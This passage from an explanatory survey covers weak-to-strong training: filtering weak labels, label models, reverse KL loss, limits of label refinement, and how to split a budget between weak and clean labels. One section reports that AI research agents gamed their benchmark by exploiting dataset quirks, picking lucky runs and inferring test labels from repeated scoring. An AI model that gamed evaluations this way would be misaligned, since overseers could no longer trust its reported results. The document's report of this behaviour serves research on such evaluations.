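For Qwen3-14B, unfiltered weak labels worked almost as well as clean labels, so even a perfect filter could add little. For OLMo2-13B, unfiltered labels added only 0.9 points, compared with 7.4 for clean labels, and filtering added another 6.2. This may be partly because the OLMo teacher was less accurate, but the Qwen teacher was also wrong almost half the time. A developer can't tell from the teacher's accuracy alone whether filtering is worthwhile.

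Filtering can determine whether weak labels help or harm the stronger model. In a mathematics experiment, Gemma 3 1B labelled problems for training Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 45.8% of the test problems before this training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels reduced this to 43.0%, while training on 500 labels chosen by a trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from clean labels.

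### What a trust function needs

In the general-knowledge tests, the trust function learned from about 100,000 labelled source questions, while each student trained on at most 2,000 target examples. Labelling those examples by hand would have required far fewer clean labels, so the method saves labelling only if the source dataset already exists or if one trust function can filter many target datasets.

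The source and target also need the same format. A trust function trained on one set of multiple-choice questions and applied to others had an average AUC of 0.92 for ranking right labels above wrong ones. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained one on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Even the 0.92 may be too favorable. With the Qwen teacher, the AUC was above 0.99 on the two ARC datasets and OpenBookQA, but only 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. MMLU comes with an auxiliary training set of about 100,000 questions from other sources, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that set, as its size suggests, the trust function was probably trained on many of the questions it later scored. The researchers instead attribute the high scores to the amount of source data.

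In the chess experiments, filtered labels sometimes worked better than clean ones. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of the test puzzles after training on filtered labels and 39.9% after training on the same number of clean labels. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the trust function had selected. The selected puzzles tended to be easier, but training on a random sample with the same mix of difficulty produced only 35.9%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The larger OLMo students did much better with clean labels. OLMo2-13B solved 54.5% of the puzzles with clean labels and 41.5% with filtered ones.

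### Letting the student answer what it knows

Discarding a doubtful label also discards the example. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a method that keeps every example but uses the student's own answer when the student probably knows it:

1. The student answers questions from ARC, a set of science questions with clean labels, and a classifier learns to predict which ones the student gets right.
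2. On the target task, the classifier estimates the probability that the student knows each answer. If this is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the training label.
3. For the remaining examples, the method keeps the weak label but moves it slightly towards the labels of similar examples. The new label is 90% the old one and 10% a weighted average of the others in the batch. If the weak label is 0.7 and that average is 0.2, the new label is 0.65.
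4. The student trains on all of these labels while the classifier continues to train on ARC.

The teacher in the main test had 1.8 billion parameters and the student had 14 billion. The table gives the PGR on three tasks, all made up of yes-or-no questions. "Two tasks, no selection" means the student learned from the weak labels and the ARC labels together, but the classifier was not used to select labels.

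| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Smoothing only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Two tasks, no selection | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The full method did best on every task, but selection accounts for only part of the improvement. On SciQ, either smoothing or the additional ARC training was enough to produce most of the gain. Selection mattered more on CosmosQA, which tests common sense.

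Like a trust function, the classifier works less well on tasks that differ from its training data. After training on ARC, its AUC was 0.89 on SciQ, another set of science questions, and 0.79 on BoolQ. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. A developer who used the classifier on GSM8K would replace weak labels with the student's own answers almost at random.

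### Filtering by agreement with a reward model

A developer without a labelled source dataset can still compare the teacher's labels with the student's. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, used such comparisons to train a reward model that selects labels. They worked with eight datasets that test different skills, including mathematics, planning and fact-checking, and with Qwen1.5 models of several sizes:

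1. The student trains on all the weak labels and then labels the same examples again.
2. Labels on which teacher and student agree become positive examples for the reward model. Where they disagree, the student's labels become negative examples.
3. The reward model, which starts as a copy of the strong model, learns to distinguish the two groups. It then accepts or rejects each of the teacher's labels.
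4. The strong model trains on all the weak labels first and on the accepted ones afterwards.

Some of the negative examples are correct, since the student is often right when the two disagree. The researchers use them anyway because they want the selected labels to differ from what the student would produce by itself. In their experiments, a student that trained on its own new labels did worse than one that trained on the teacher's.

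The method raised the PGR from about 0.3 to about 0.5 with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter student improved little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its teacher's labels were already mostly correct, so the reward model had few errors to remove. They also found that the skills were largely independent. For example, using worse labels for mathematics did not noticeably harm the student's other skills, so a developer can concentrate on filtering the worst dataset.

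This approach needs no clean labels beyond those used to train the teacher, but the teacher and student can agree on a wrong label. If both misread "not bad", their shared mistake becomes a positive example for the reward model, which learns to accept similar mistakes.

An independent reward model avoids some of this risk, if a good one exists. In one mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a student with 4 billion parameters scored 23.3% when a reward model with 72 billion parameters chose its training data, compared with 22.0% with a trust function and 22.9% with clean labels. However, this hardly counts as weak supervision, because the reward model was 18 times the student's size.

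### Combining several labellers

A shop with three small models could take a majority vote on each review, but this ignores differences in their accuracy. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time, models B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. For "Arrived in two days and broke in three", A answers "dissatisfied" while B and C answer "satisfied". If both kinds of review are equally common, the probability that the customer was dissatisfied is

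$$\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.144}{0.180}=0.8.$$

The majority is therefore probably wrong. Over many reviews, a majority vote would be right 79.2% of the time, less often than A alone.

A label model makes this calculation without requiring each labeller's accuracy as an input. Dawid and Skene proposed an early version in 1979 for medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patients. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each labeller's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the better labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This is an example of expectation–maximisation, or EM.

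Snorkel, which Ratner and colleagues described in 2017, applies the same idea to software. Users write short rules, such as "label a review dissatisfied if it mentions a refund", and can add the outputs of existing models. Each rule may leave some examples unlabelled. Snorkel estimates each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree, combines their answers into soft labels, and trains a separate model on them. That model can learn from the whole text, so it can also label reviews that no rule covers.

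To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, let *pᵢ* be the accuracy of labeller *i* and *gᵢⱼ* the share of reviews on which *i* and *j* agree. If their errors are independent and equally likely for both kinds of review, then

$$2g_{ij}-1=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Three labellers give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies, provided that each labeller does better than chance. In the example, A agrees with B on 58% of reviews and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. Combining the equations for A gives

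$$(2p_A-1)^2=\frac{0.16\times0.16}{0.04}=0.64,$$

so *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.9, as it should be.

The calculation fails badly if the labellers share their mistakes. Suppose B and C are copies of one model, so they agree on every review. A still agrees with each of them 58% of the time, but the 0.04 in the equation becomes 1. The label model then estimates that A is 58% accurate and that B and C are perfect. It would use B and C's label every time, so its labels would be 60% accurate even though A is 90% accurate.

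Real models rarely share every mistake, but partial overlap causes the same kind of error on a smaller scale. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, so a new teacher may contribute less independent evidence than its accuracy suggests. Snorkel can account for dependencies between sources, but the developer or the software has to identify them first. Even perfect estimates of accuracy would not fully settle which labeller to trust, because the student inherits some errors and filters out others.

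Keeping only the examples on which two teachers agreed gave mixed results. In tests by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, OLMo2-13B reached 76.7% with this filter, two points higher than with random weak labels, but Qwen3-14B reached 85.1%, almost a point lower.

### Reversing the training loss

A developer can also leave the labels alone and change how the student fits them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, reverse the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises the forward version, in which the teacher's probabilities *p* determine how much each answer counts. In the reverse version, the student's probabilities *q* do:

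$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Both losses are smallest when the student matches the teacher, so they lead to different results only when the student can't match every label. Suppose the student can't tell three reviews apart, so it must give them the same probability of being "satisfied". The teacher's probabilities are 0.98, 0.3 and 0.2. The forward loss is smallest at their average, 0.49. The reverse loss averages the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead, which gives 0.63. The very confident label has much more influence under the reverse loss, and it changes the student's answer from "dissatisfied" to "satisfied".

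This helps when the teacher's confident labels are more reliable than its others, but hurts when its confident labels are wrong, as with the misread negations.

Yao and colleagues also prove a guarantee similar to the one for squared error. If *f* gives the true probabilities, *w* the teacher's and *s* the student's, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\|s)\le\mathrm{KL}(f\|w)-\mathrm{KL}(s\|w).$$

The student's gain is again at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher if the student can represent the true function and its available functions form a convex set. The researchers say training only the final layer satisfies the convexity condition. But averaging the probabilities of two such classifiers generally gives a function that no classifier of this kind can represent, so the condition holds only approximately.

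*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* independently tests reverse KL with two teachers on three tasks. Reverse KL had a higher PGR than ordinary fine-tuning in all six cases, by 0.02 to 0.16, and did better than the confidence loss in four. With GPT-2 as the teacher on BoolQ, the confidence loss produced a negative PGR, while reverse KL reached 0.06. Reversing the loss therefore seems safe and needs no extra data, but the improvement can be very small.

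### Automating the search for better methods

Filters, label models and losses can be combined in many ways, and testing the combinations takes researchers a long time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this task to nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, ran experiments and shared their findings with each other.

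The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers built three testbeds, each with yes-or-no labels and a second test set that differed from the training data:

- **Chat preferences.** The model judges which of two responses is better.
- **Mathematics.** It judges whether a solution is correct. The second test set uses problems from AIME, a difficult American competition.
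- **Code.** It judges whether a program solves a problem. Training uses easy to medium problems, and the second test set uses harder ones.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The two results are not fully comparable, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Their sandbox contained no clean labels for the training or test examples, but every score gave them some information about the test labels. The agents used these scores to choose methods, so they were indirectly using clean data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

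### Correcting labels with the student's judgement

One of the agents' methods, called EM posterior, corrects the weak labels instead of discarding them. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data:

1. The method asks the untrained strong model which of two responses is better, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the responses. Its average preference becomes the initial estimate of the right answer.
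2. For each example, the method records the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses these features to estimate how often the teacher is wrong on examples of each kind, without any clean labels.
4. It combines the teacher's label with the initial estimate by Bayes' rule, which gives a corrected soft label.
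5. The student trains on the corrected labels. The method then uses the student's predictions to estimate the teacher's error rates again and update the labels. It repeats this step once.

In the shop example, suppose the strong model gives a probability of 0.2 that the customer whose purchase broke after three days was satisfied, while the teacher answers "satisfied". On reviews of this kind, the teacher gives that answer for 80% of satisfied customers and 40% of dissatisfied ones. The corrected probability is

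$$\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.4}=0.33,$$

so the label becomes "dissatisfied". If the teacher gave the answer for 95% of satisfied customers and only 5% of dissatisfied ones, the probability would be 0.83 and the teacher's label would stand.

The method resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that the teacher's error rate can vary from example to example and there are only two labellers, the teacher and the student. Two labellers provide only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine both accuracies, so the method depends heavily on the strong model's initial judgement.

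Other agents filtered or reordered the data. One selected half of the examples using a version of overlap density and reached 0.75. Another trained the student on the teacher's most confident labels first and then on all the labels, and reached 0.68. Zhou and colleagues also improved their students with the opposite order, training on all the labels first and the selected ones afterwards, so there may be no single best order.

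### Did the agents' methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two of the methods that had worked best on the chat data to mathematics and code, allowing only the settings to change. According to Anthropic's project summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the most effective method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

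The agents also found ways to raise their scores without making better use of weak labels. They exploited accidental patterns in the datasets, ran programs to see whether they worked, picked lucky training runs and inferred some test labels from changes in the score. The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and fixing one often led the agents to find another. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. A company that uses agents to tune its filters would need a final test set that the agents cannot query.

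The researchers then tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which responses people found more helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls EM posterior the agents' most effective method, although its PGR of 0.78 on the chat data was well below the best result of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They obtained these preferences only by forcing the model to choose between A and B, and suggest that letting it reason first might work better. For now, the gains on small open models are not evidence that the method would improve a production model.

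### Why corrected labels can stay wrong

Some errors may remain no matter how many weak labels a developer corrects. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* for a mathematical model in which the developer never sees a clean label for the target task.

In their framework, a language model has several ways of responding, called concepts. Suppose the shop wants its large model to answer customers in a friendly tone. The large model has the right content for each concept, so its friendly replies are excellent, but it also writes formal ones. The small model has the right mix of concepts because it always writes friendly replies, but many of them contain factual mistakes.

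Ordinary training on the small model's replies teaches the large model the right tone, but also some of the small model's factual mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an estimator trained on such data does not converge to the target as the data grows, even if the training also includes the large model's own outputs.

In label refinement, the large model reads several of the small model's replies and then writes new ones, which become the training labels. This avoids many of the factual mistakes, but the large model has to infer from the examples which tone the shop wants. If *q*(*k*′|*x*) is the probability of concept *k*′ in the target and *P*(*k*|*x*, *k*′) is the probability that the model infers *k* when the right concept is *k*′, the refined labels use concept *k* with probability

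$$\hat q(k\mid x)=\sum_{k'}q(k'\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,k').$$

If the large model infers "friendly" only 90% of the time, 10% of the new replies will be formal. That share stays the same whether the shop generates a thousand replies or a million. Putting more examples in each prompt may lower it, but generally not to zero.

Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealised procedure that does converge to the target. It separates the large model's responses into concepts, uses the small model's responses to estimate how often each concept should occur, and matches the small model's concepts to the large model's. The shop would then train only on the large model's own friendly replies. The procedure requires the concepts to be distinguishable and each of the small model's concepts to be closest to the right one in the large model. They consider it impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

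They tested a simple version with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, which had to learn a particular persona from four weaker models. Ordinary weak training reduced its accuracy. Refinement preserved accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona. Grouping the strong model's own responses and training on the group closest to the weak data preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. This was a toy problem with one desirable and one undesirable persona, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show that the method would work on a realistic task.

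The proof is compatible with the more favorable theories of weak-to-strong training because they make different assumptions. In those theories, for example, the student may be unable to represent the teacher's mistakes, whereas in the proof's setting it can represent them and the data doesn't show that they are mistakes.

### What clean labels would change

This result assumes that the shop has no clean labels for the target task. With enough of them, it could train on the right replies directly. With fewer, it could still detect the remaining bias. If 10% of the refined replies were formal, a staff member who read 200 of them would find about 20 formal ones and could tell that the refinement was incomplete.

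Clean labels would also prevent the label model's worst error. On 200 reviews labelled by staff, model A would get about 180 right and the two copies about 120 each, with a margin of error of a few percentage points. The shop would then know that the copies were not perfect, however often they agreed.

A filter needs clean labels too if the developer wants some assurance about the labels it keeps. Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose a threshold for their trust scores with a small clean set from the target task. If *n* of these examples pass the threshold and a share *r* of their weak labels are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with 95% confidence, at most

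$$r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

If 500 examples pass and 4% of their labels are wrong, the limit is about 9.5%. Even if the developer finds no errors, at least 150 examples must pass for the limit to fall below 10%. The formula applies to a threshold fixed in advance, so a developer who tries many thresholds needs a larger clean set for the same assurance. In the researchers' test, only 16.1% of the weak labels remained at a target error rate of 10%.

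## When are many cheap labels worth more than a few good ones?

Suppose a clean label costs the shop one unit of money and a weak label costs a tenth of a unit. By the earlier rule for random errors, a weak label that is right with probability *a* carries (2*a* − 1)² of the information in a clean one. At 70% accuracy that is 0.16, so one unit buys ten weak labels that are together worth 1.6 clean ones. If a weak label costs a fraction *c* of the price of a clean one, the value per unit of money is

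$$\frac{(2a-1)^2}{c}$$

clean labels. Weak labels are the better buy when this is above 1, which requires an accuracy above (1 + √*c*)/2. When *c* is 0.1, the break-even accuracy is about 66%. The shop's small model is only 60% accurate, so ten of its labels are worth 0.4 of a clean one, and the staff's labels would be the better buy.

### What labels cost

In 2026, a model's label can cost much less than a tenth as much as a person's, though some commercial models cost more than that. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared labels for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments, paying crowdworkers $0.083 per label and about $0.001 for GPT-5.2. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a cost of £0.41 for an example labelled by three crowdworkers. It estimates at most $0.0025 for a language model run on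 one's own hardware, but $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system for checking short videos in which a locally run model cost 6.8% as much per video as a person, and commercial models cost 34% to 51% as much.

The table converts these prices into break-even accuracies, using an exchange rate of about $1.33 to the pound.

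| Labeller | Price relative to human labels | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, comments | 1/77 | 56% |
| Self-hosted model, sentiment | 1/220 | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, sentiment | 2/3 | 91% |
| Local model, videos | 0.068 | 63% |
| Commercial models, videos | 0.34 to 0.51 | 79% to 86% |

The last column assumes random errors and perfect human labels, but crowdworkers make mistakes too. An expert who relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them.

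The initial price of both human and model labels can understate their true cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded some workers' answers after paying for them, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. According to the paper, the price of a commercial model may not reflect the true cost of its labels either, since running a model on a university's own cluster would have cost more.

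Experts are far more expensive. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, specialists earn an average of $111 an hour through Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI developers, while the average AI trainer earns $31. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates of up to $400 for attorneys. At $111 an hour, a label that takes a specialist five minutes costs $9.25. A label costing $0.0025 would break even with it at an accuracy of 51%.

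The total cost includes the 1,000 clean labels the shop used to train its small model, the teacher. The teacher's 100,000 weak labels are worth about 4,000 clean ones, which would cost 4,000 units. If each weak label costs a tenth of a unit, the total is 11,000 units and the shop loses money, but at 1/77 of a unit each, the total is about 2,300 units and the shop saves money.

At prices this low, the cost of weak labels rarely determines whether many of them are worth more than a few good ones. That depends more on how long the student keeps improving as it trains on additional weak labels.

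### Why the returns fall

Systematic errors limit how much weak labels can be worth, however many there are. If all errors were random, a million weak labels would be worth ten times as much as 100,000. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) calculates the limit for "surrogate data", meaning cheap data, such as a model's labels, from any source other than the one the developer cares about.

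Their simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose the shop wants to know a product's true average rating. The staff's ratings of its reviews are correct on average, while the small model's are too high by *b* stars. Both vary around their own average with a variance of 1. If the shop pools *n* clean and *m* weak ratings, the expected squared error of its estimate is

$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2b^2+\frac{1}{n+m}.$$

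More weak ratings shrink the second term but push the first towards *b*². The shop can avoid this by calculating the two averages separately and giving the weak one a smaller weight, *α*. With the best possible *α*, the formula in Jain and colleagues' paper simplifies to

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{\,n+\dfrac{1}{b^2+1/m}\,}.$$

The table compares the methods for 100 clean and 10,000 weak ratings.

| | Weak ratings 0.1 stars too high | Weak ratings 0.3 stars too high |
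|---|---|---|
| Error with clean ratings only | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Error after pooling | 0.0099 | 0.0883 |
| Error with the best weight | 0.0050 | 0.0090 |
| Best weight for the weak average | 50% | 10% |

Clean ratings alone would give an error of 1/*n*, so the weak ratings replace 1/(*b*² + 1/*m*) clean ones. However many weak ratings the shop buys, that number stays below 1/*b*², which is 100 when the bias is 0.1 and about 11 when it is 0.3. With a bias of 0.1, the first 100 weak ratings replace 50 clean ones, and the next 9,900 replace only another 49. If a weak rating costs a tenth as much as a clean one, the first 100 cost as much as 10 clean ratings, and the next 9,900 cost as much as 990.

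With the best weight, weak ratings never increase the expected error, even if they have nothing to do with the product. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating at least three averages at once. Moving the estimates slightly towards an arbitrary point reduces their total expected error. But the best weight depends on the bias, which the shop can't determine from the weak ratings, so developers try several weights and keep the one that works best on clean validation data.

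For more complicated models, Jain and colleagues propose a scaling law. Let *Eₙ* be the avoidable error after training on *n* clean examples alone, *Eₘ* the error after training on *m* surrogate examples alone, and *E*<sub>∞</sub> the error that would remain with unlimited surrogate examples. Then the error of a model trained on both is approximately

$$\alpha^2E_\infty+\left[\alpha^2(E_m-E_\infty)^{1/\beta}+(1-\alpha)^2E_n^{1/\beta}\right]^{\beta},$$

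where the exponent *β* describes how quickly the error falls with more data. When *β* is 1, this is the formula for the average rating. A developer can train a few models on each source separately, fit the curves, and predict how much a larger purchase of cheap data would help.

Jain and colleagues tested the law on IMDb film reviews, using Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and Goodreads book reviews as the cheap data. They also tested it on photographs and on cancer patients' survival. The law predicted the errors well for most mixtures. In the film review tests, adding more cheap data sometimes made the model worse when the data was pooled without weights. However, the cheap data in these tests came from different sources instead of from a weak model, so its errors may have had a different structure from a weak model's errors.

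Later theories agree that the proportion matters. Shidani and Farghly (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, derive a best ratio of synthetic to real data, with higher error on either side. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that if the synthetic share stays fixed, some error generally remains however large the dataset becomes. This is compatible with Jain and colleagues' more optimistic result, because their method can reduce the influence of the cheap data as clean data accumulates. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) points out that earlier analysis of such mixtures assumed features that vary equally in every direction, which real features rarely do.

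### Dividing a budget between weak and clean labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured these effects in language models in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They mainly used the same models as the replication by EleutherAI, where they work, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. Their seven datasets of yes-or-no questions came largely from the collection that Burns and colleagues used, and covered subjects such as science, grammar and common sense.

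Mallen and Belrose assume that a clean label costs 1 unit and a weak label costs 0.10. They invented these prices, and they have in mind tasks on which a clean label costs far more than a dollar. Their budgets exclude the 8,000 clean labels they used to fine-tune the teacher. Those labels would cost almost twice as much as the largest budget in their main table, so the results apply to a developer who already has a cheap labeller.

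The student trains in two stages, first on weak labels and then on clean labels for different examples. Each stage ends when the student stops improving on validation data with the same kind of label. The validation labels count towards the budget. If the developer buys only one kind of label, the student skips the other stage.

Mallen and Belrose found three regimes:

- Up to about 64 units, the developer can't afford enough labels of either kind to train the student fully. The whole budget should go on weak labels. They call this the quantity-dominant regime.
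- From about 256 to 512 units, the developer can afford enough weak labels but not enough clean ones. In this mixed regime, it is best to buy many weak labels and some clean ones.
- From about 1,024 units, the developer can afford enough clean labels and should buy nothing else. This is the quality-dominant regime.

An appendix to *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* also gives results for weak labels at 0.50 and 0.01 units. The table shows the student's average accuracy on three of the datasets, with the best share of weak labels in brackets. Guessing would score 50%.

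| Budget | Weak labels at 0.50 | Weak labels at 0.10 | Weak labels at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 50% (none) | 60% (all) | 70% (all) |
| 65 | 56% (0.9) | 70% (all) | 74% (all) |
| 257 | 63% (0.9) | 77% (0.9) | 77% (0.9) |
| 1,025 | 80% (none) | 82% (0.3) | 82% (0.3) |
| 4,097 | 87% (none) | 87% (none) | 87% (none) |

The shares are fractions of the number of labels, not of the money spent. When weak labels cost 0.10 units each, a weak-label share of 0.9 on a budget of 257 units means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 clean ones, splitting the money roughly in half. On a budget of 1,025 units, a weak-label share of 0.3 uses about 4% of the money.

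Cutting the price of weak labels from 0.10 to 0.01 raised accuracy by 10 points at the smallest budget shown and by 4 points at the next. At budgets of 257 units or more, the lower price made no difference. With that much to spend, the student had already learned nearly everything it could from the weak labels, as the theory of surrogate data would predict.

The table also shows how much the weak labels contributed. With 257 units, clean labels alone could have reached at most the 63% in the first column, because spending the whole budget on them was always an option. Adding weak labels at 0.10 raised this to 77%. At 1,025 units, clean labels alone reached 80% and the best mixture 82%. That difference is no larger than the standard deviation between training runs, so the benefit had almost disappeared. The table probably overstates the benefit of weak labels slightly, because Mallen and Belrose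 tried many divisions of each budget and reported the best, while a developer has to choose one in advance.

The middle regime depends on the teacher. When Mallen and Belrose replaced the small teacher with Qwen1.5 4B, weak labels alone worked better, and there was less reason to mix in clean ones.

### Worked examples and uncertain questions

Mallen and Belrose improved on this procedure by putting two examples with weak labels in the student's prompt during fine-tuning. With weak labels at 0.10, this raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at 65 units and from 82% to 84% at 1,025. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the fine-tuning labels, but hardly on whether the labels in the prompt were weak or clean.

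Prompting the student also reduced the benefit of weak labels. With a budget of 257 units, a prompted student fine-tuned only on clean labels reached 73%, compared with at most 63% without the prompt. The best mixture with a prompt reached 77%, so fine-tuning on weak labels added about 4 points instead of at least 14. The 73% result varied by 10 points between runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. Prompting without fine-tuning reached 58% with the smallest budget, 5 units, and did not improve with larger budgets.

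Another variant, uncertainty sampling, uses the student to choose which examples receive clean labels. After training on weak labels, the student answers the remaining questions, and experts label those on which its probability is closest to 0.5. This gave 79% at a budget of 257 units, 2 points more than choosing at random, but no improvement at the other budgets. Experts also have to wait until the first stage of training has finished. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing informative comments for labelling and found no reliable advantage over random selection, so a developer can't count on the 2-point gain.

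Adding the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues didn't help much either, which fits their own results for small students.

### Larger students need fewer clean labels

Mallen and Belrose used MMLU, a collection of exam questions, to test how the balance between label quantity and quality changes with the size of the student model. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, and were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or even 1,024 clean labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge stored in Llama 3 8B, but it brought out most of the knowledge stored in Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten clean labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for it.

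The researchers describe this as weak evidence because the models differed in more than size. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o mini in ways that make exam questions especially easy for it, and the researchers had less control over the fine-tuning service than over their own training. Three models from two developers are also too few to establish a trend.

If the trend holds, the case for weak labels becomes weaker as student models grow. Ten specialist labels at $9.25 each cost less than $100, so weak labels can't save much. But clean labels may also become more expensive, because stronger models are used for harder work. If judging one answer took a specialist a full day at $111 an hour, a clean label would cost almost $900, and a thousand would cost nearly $900,000. Weak labels are most useful for tasks like this, provided a weak model can label them better than chance.

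Mallen and Belrose did not test such tasks. They used yes-or-no questions from standard benchmarks. These questions resemble ordinary pretraining text, which makes the answers easier to elicit. A more demanding test would use preferences between attempts at long, difficult tasks. They also didn't use people as weak labellers, and people's mistakes may differ from those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They note that their benchmarks aren't reliable enough to measure accuracy above 99%, where clean labels might matter more for settling unusual cases.

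### Results from other fields

The choice between quantity and quality also depends on the type of error. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) trains models to map features in satellite images, using either clean labels for a quarter of the images or labels with deliberate errors for all of them. At error level L1, the larger set almost always produced the better model. The exception was a dataset of burn scars with omission errors, in which the labels leave out some of the burnt land. The model learns from these labels that burnt land is unburnt, and adding more images with the same error doesn't correct it.

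According to the same paper, a developer who has already paid for a large set of noisy labels can ignore what they cost and need only consider whether the improvement from clean labels would justify their cost.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares human-checked and model-generated labels for training a system that finds the accounting rule relevant to a piece of text. People had checked 1,616 examples, and three language models agreed on another 4,930. The human labels gave better results for rules in the training data, and the model labels gave better results for other rules. The paper recommends the model labels as a practical alternative because they were a free by-product of earlier work. But the confidence intervals overlapped, and the test included only 25 rules absent from the training data, so the comparison does not establish that either set was better.

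### What else could the money buy?

The cheapest alternative to weak labels is to prompt the strong model. Prompting needs no training labels beyond a few examples, and for some current models it already brings out most of the ability that fine-tuning could. Training can still improve on prompting. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which several language models labelled 48,330 examples of possible media bias by majority vote. Classifiers trained on these labels scored 5% to 9% higher on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of classification quality, than the prompted language models that had produced the labels. The shop should therefore test its large model with a good prompt before buying any weak labels, and use that score as the baseline.

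The strong model can also label the training data itself. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents ICM, a method that looks for labels that all reflect a single concept as the model understands it. The model then trains on these labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K's mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. On a set of preferences between chatbot responses, it worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also used ICM to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. Compared with a version trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, it scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, and its average score was similar.

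If results like these extend to other tasks, a weak teacher adds little when the student has already learned the distinction its developer wants. A teacher is more useful when the distinction is specific to the developer. For instance, the shop may count a customer as satisfied only if they kept the product, a rule its large model can't infer from the reviews.

A third option is to buy labels from a model stronger than the student. *Distill or Annotate?* (2023) compares this with human annotation for training small models and finds that labels from a large teacher usually gave better results for the same budget. Hakimi and colleagues found something similar with newer models. Their classifiers did considerably better with 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $28, than with 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The advantage disappeared when the prompt used one general question instead of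 the two that the crowdworkers had answered, first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it was negative about them.
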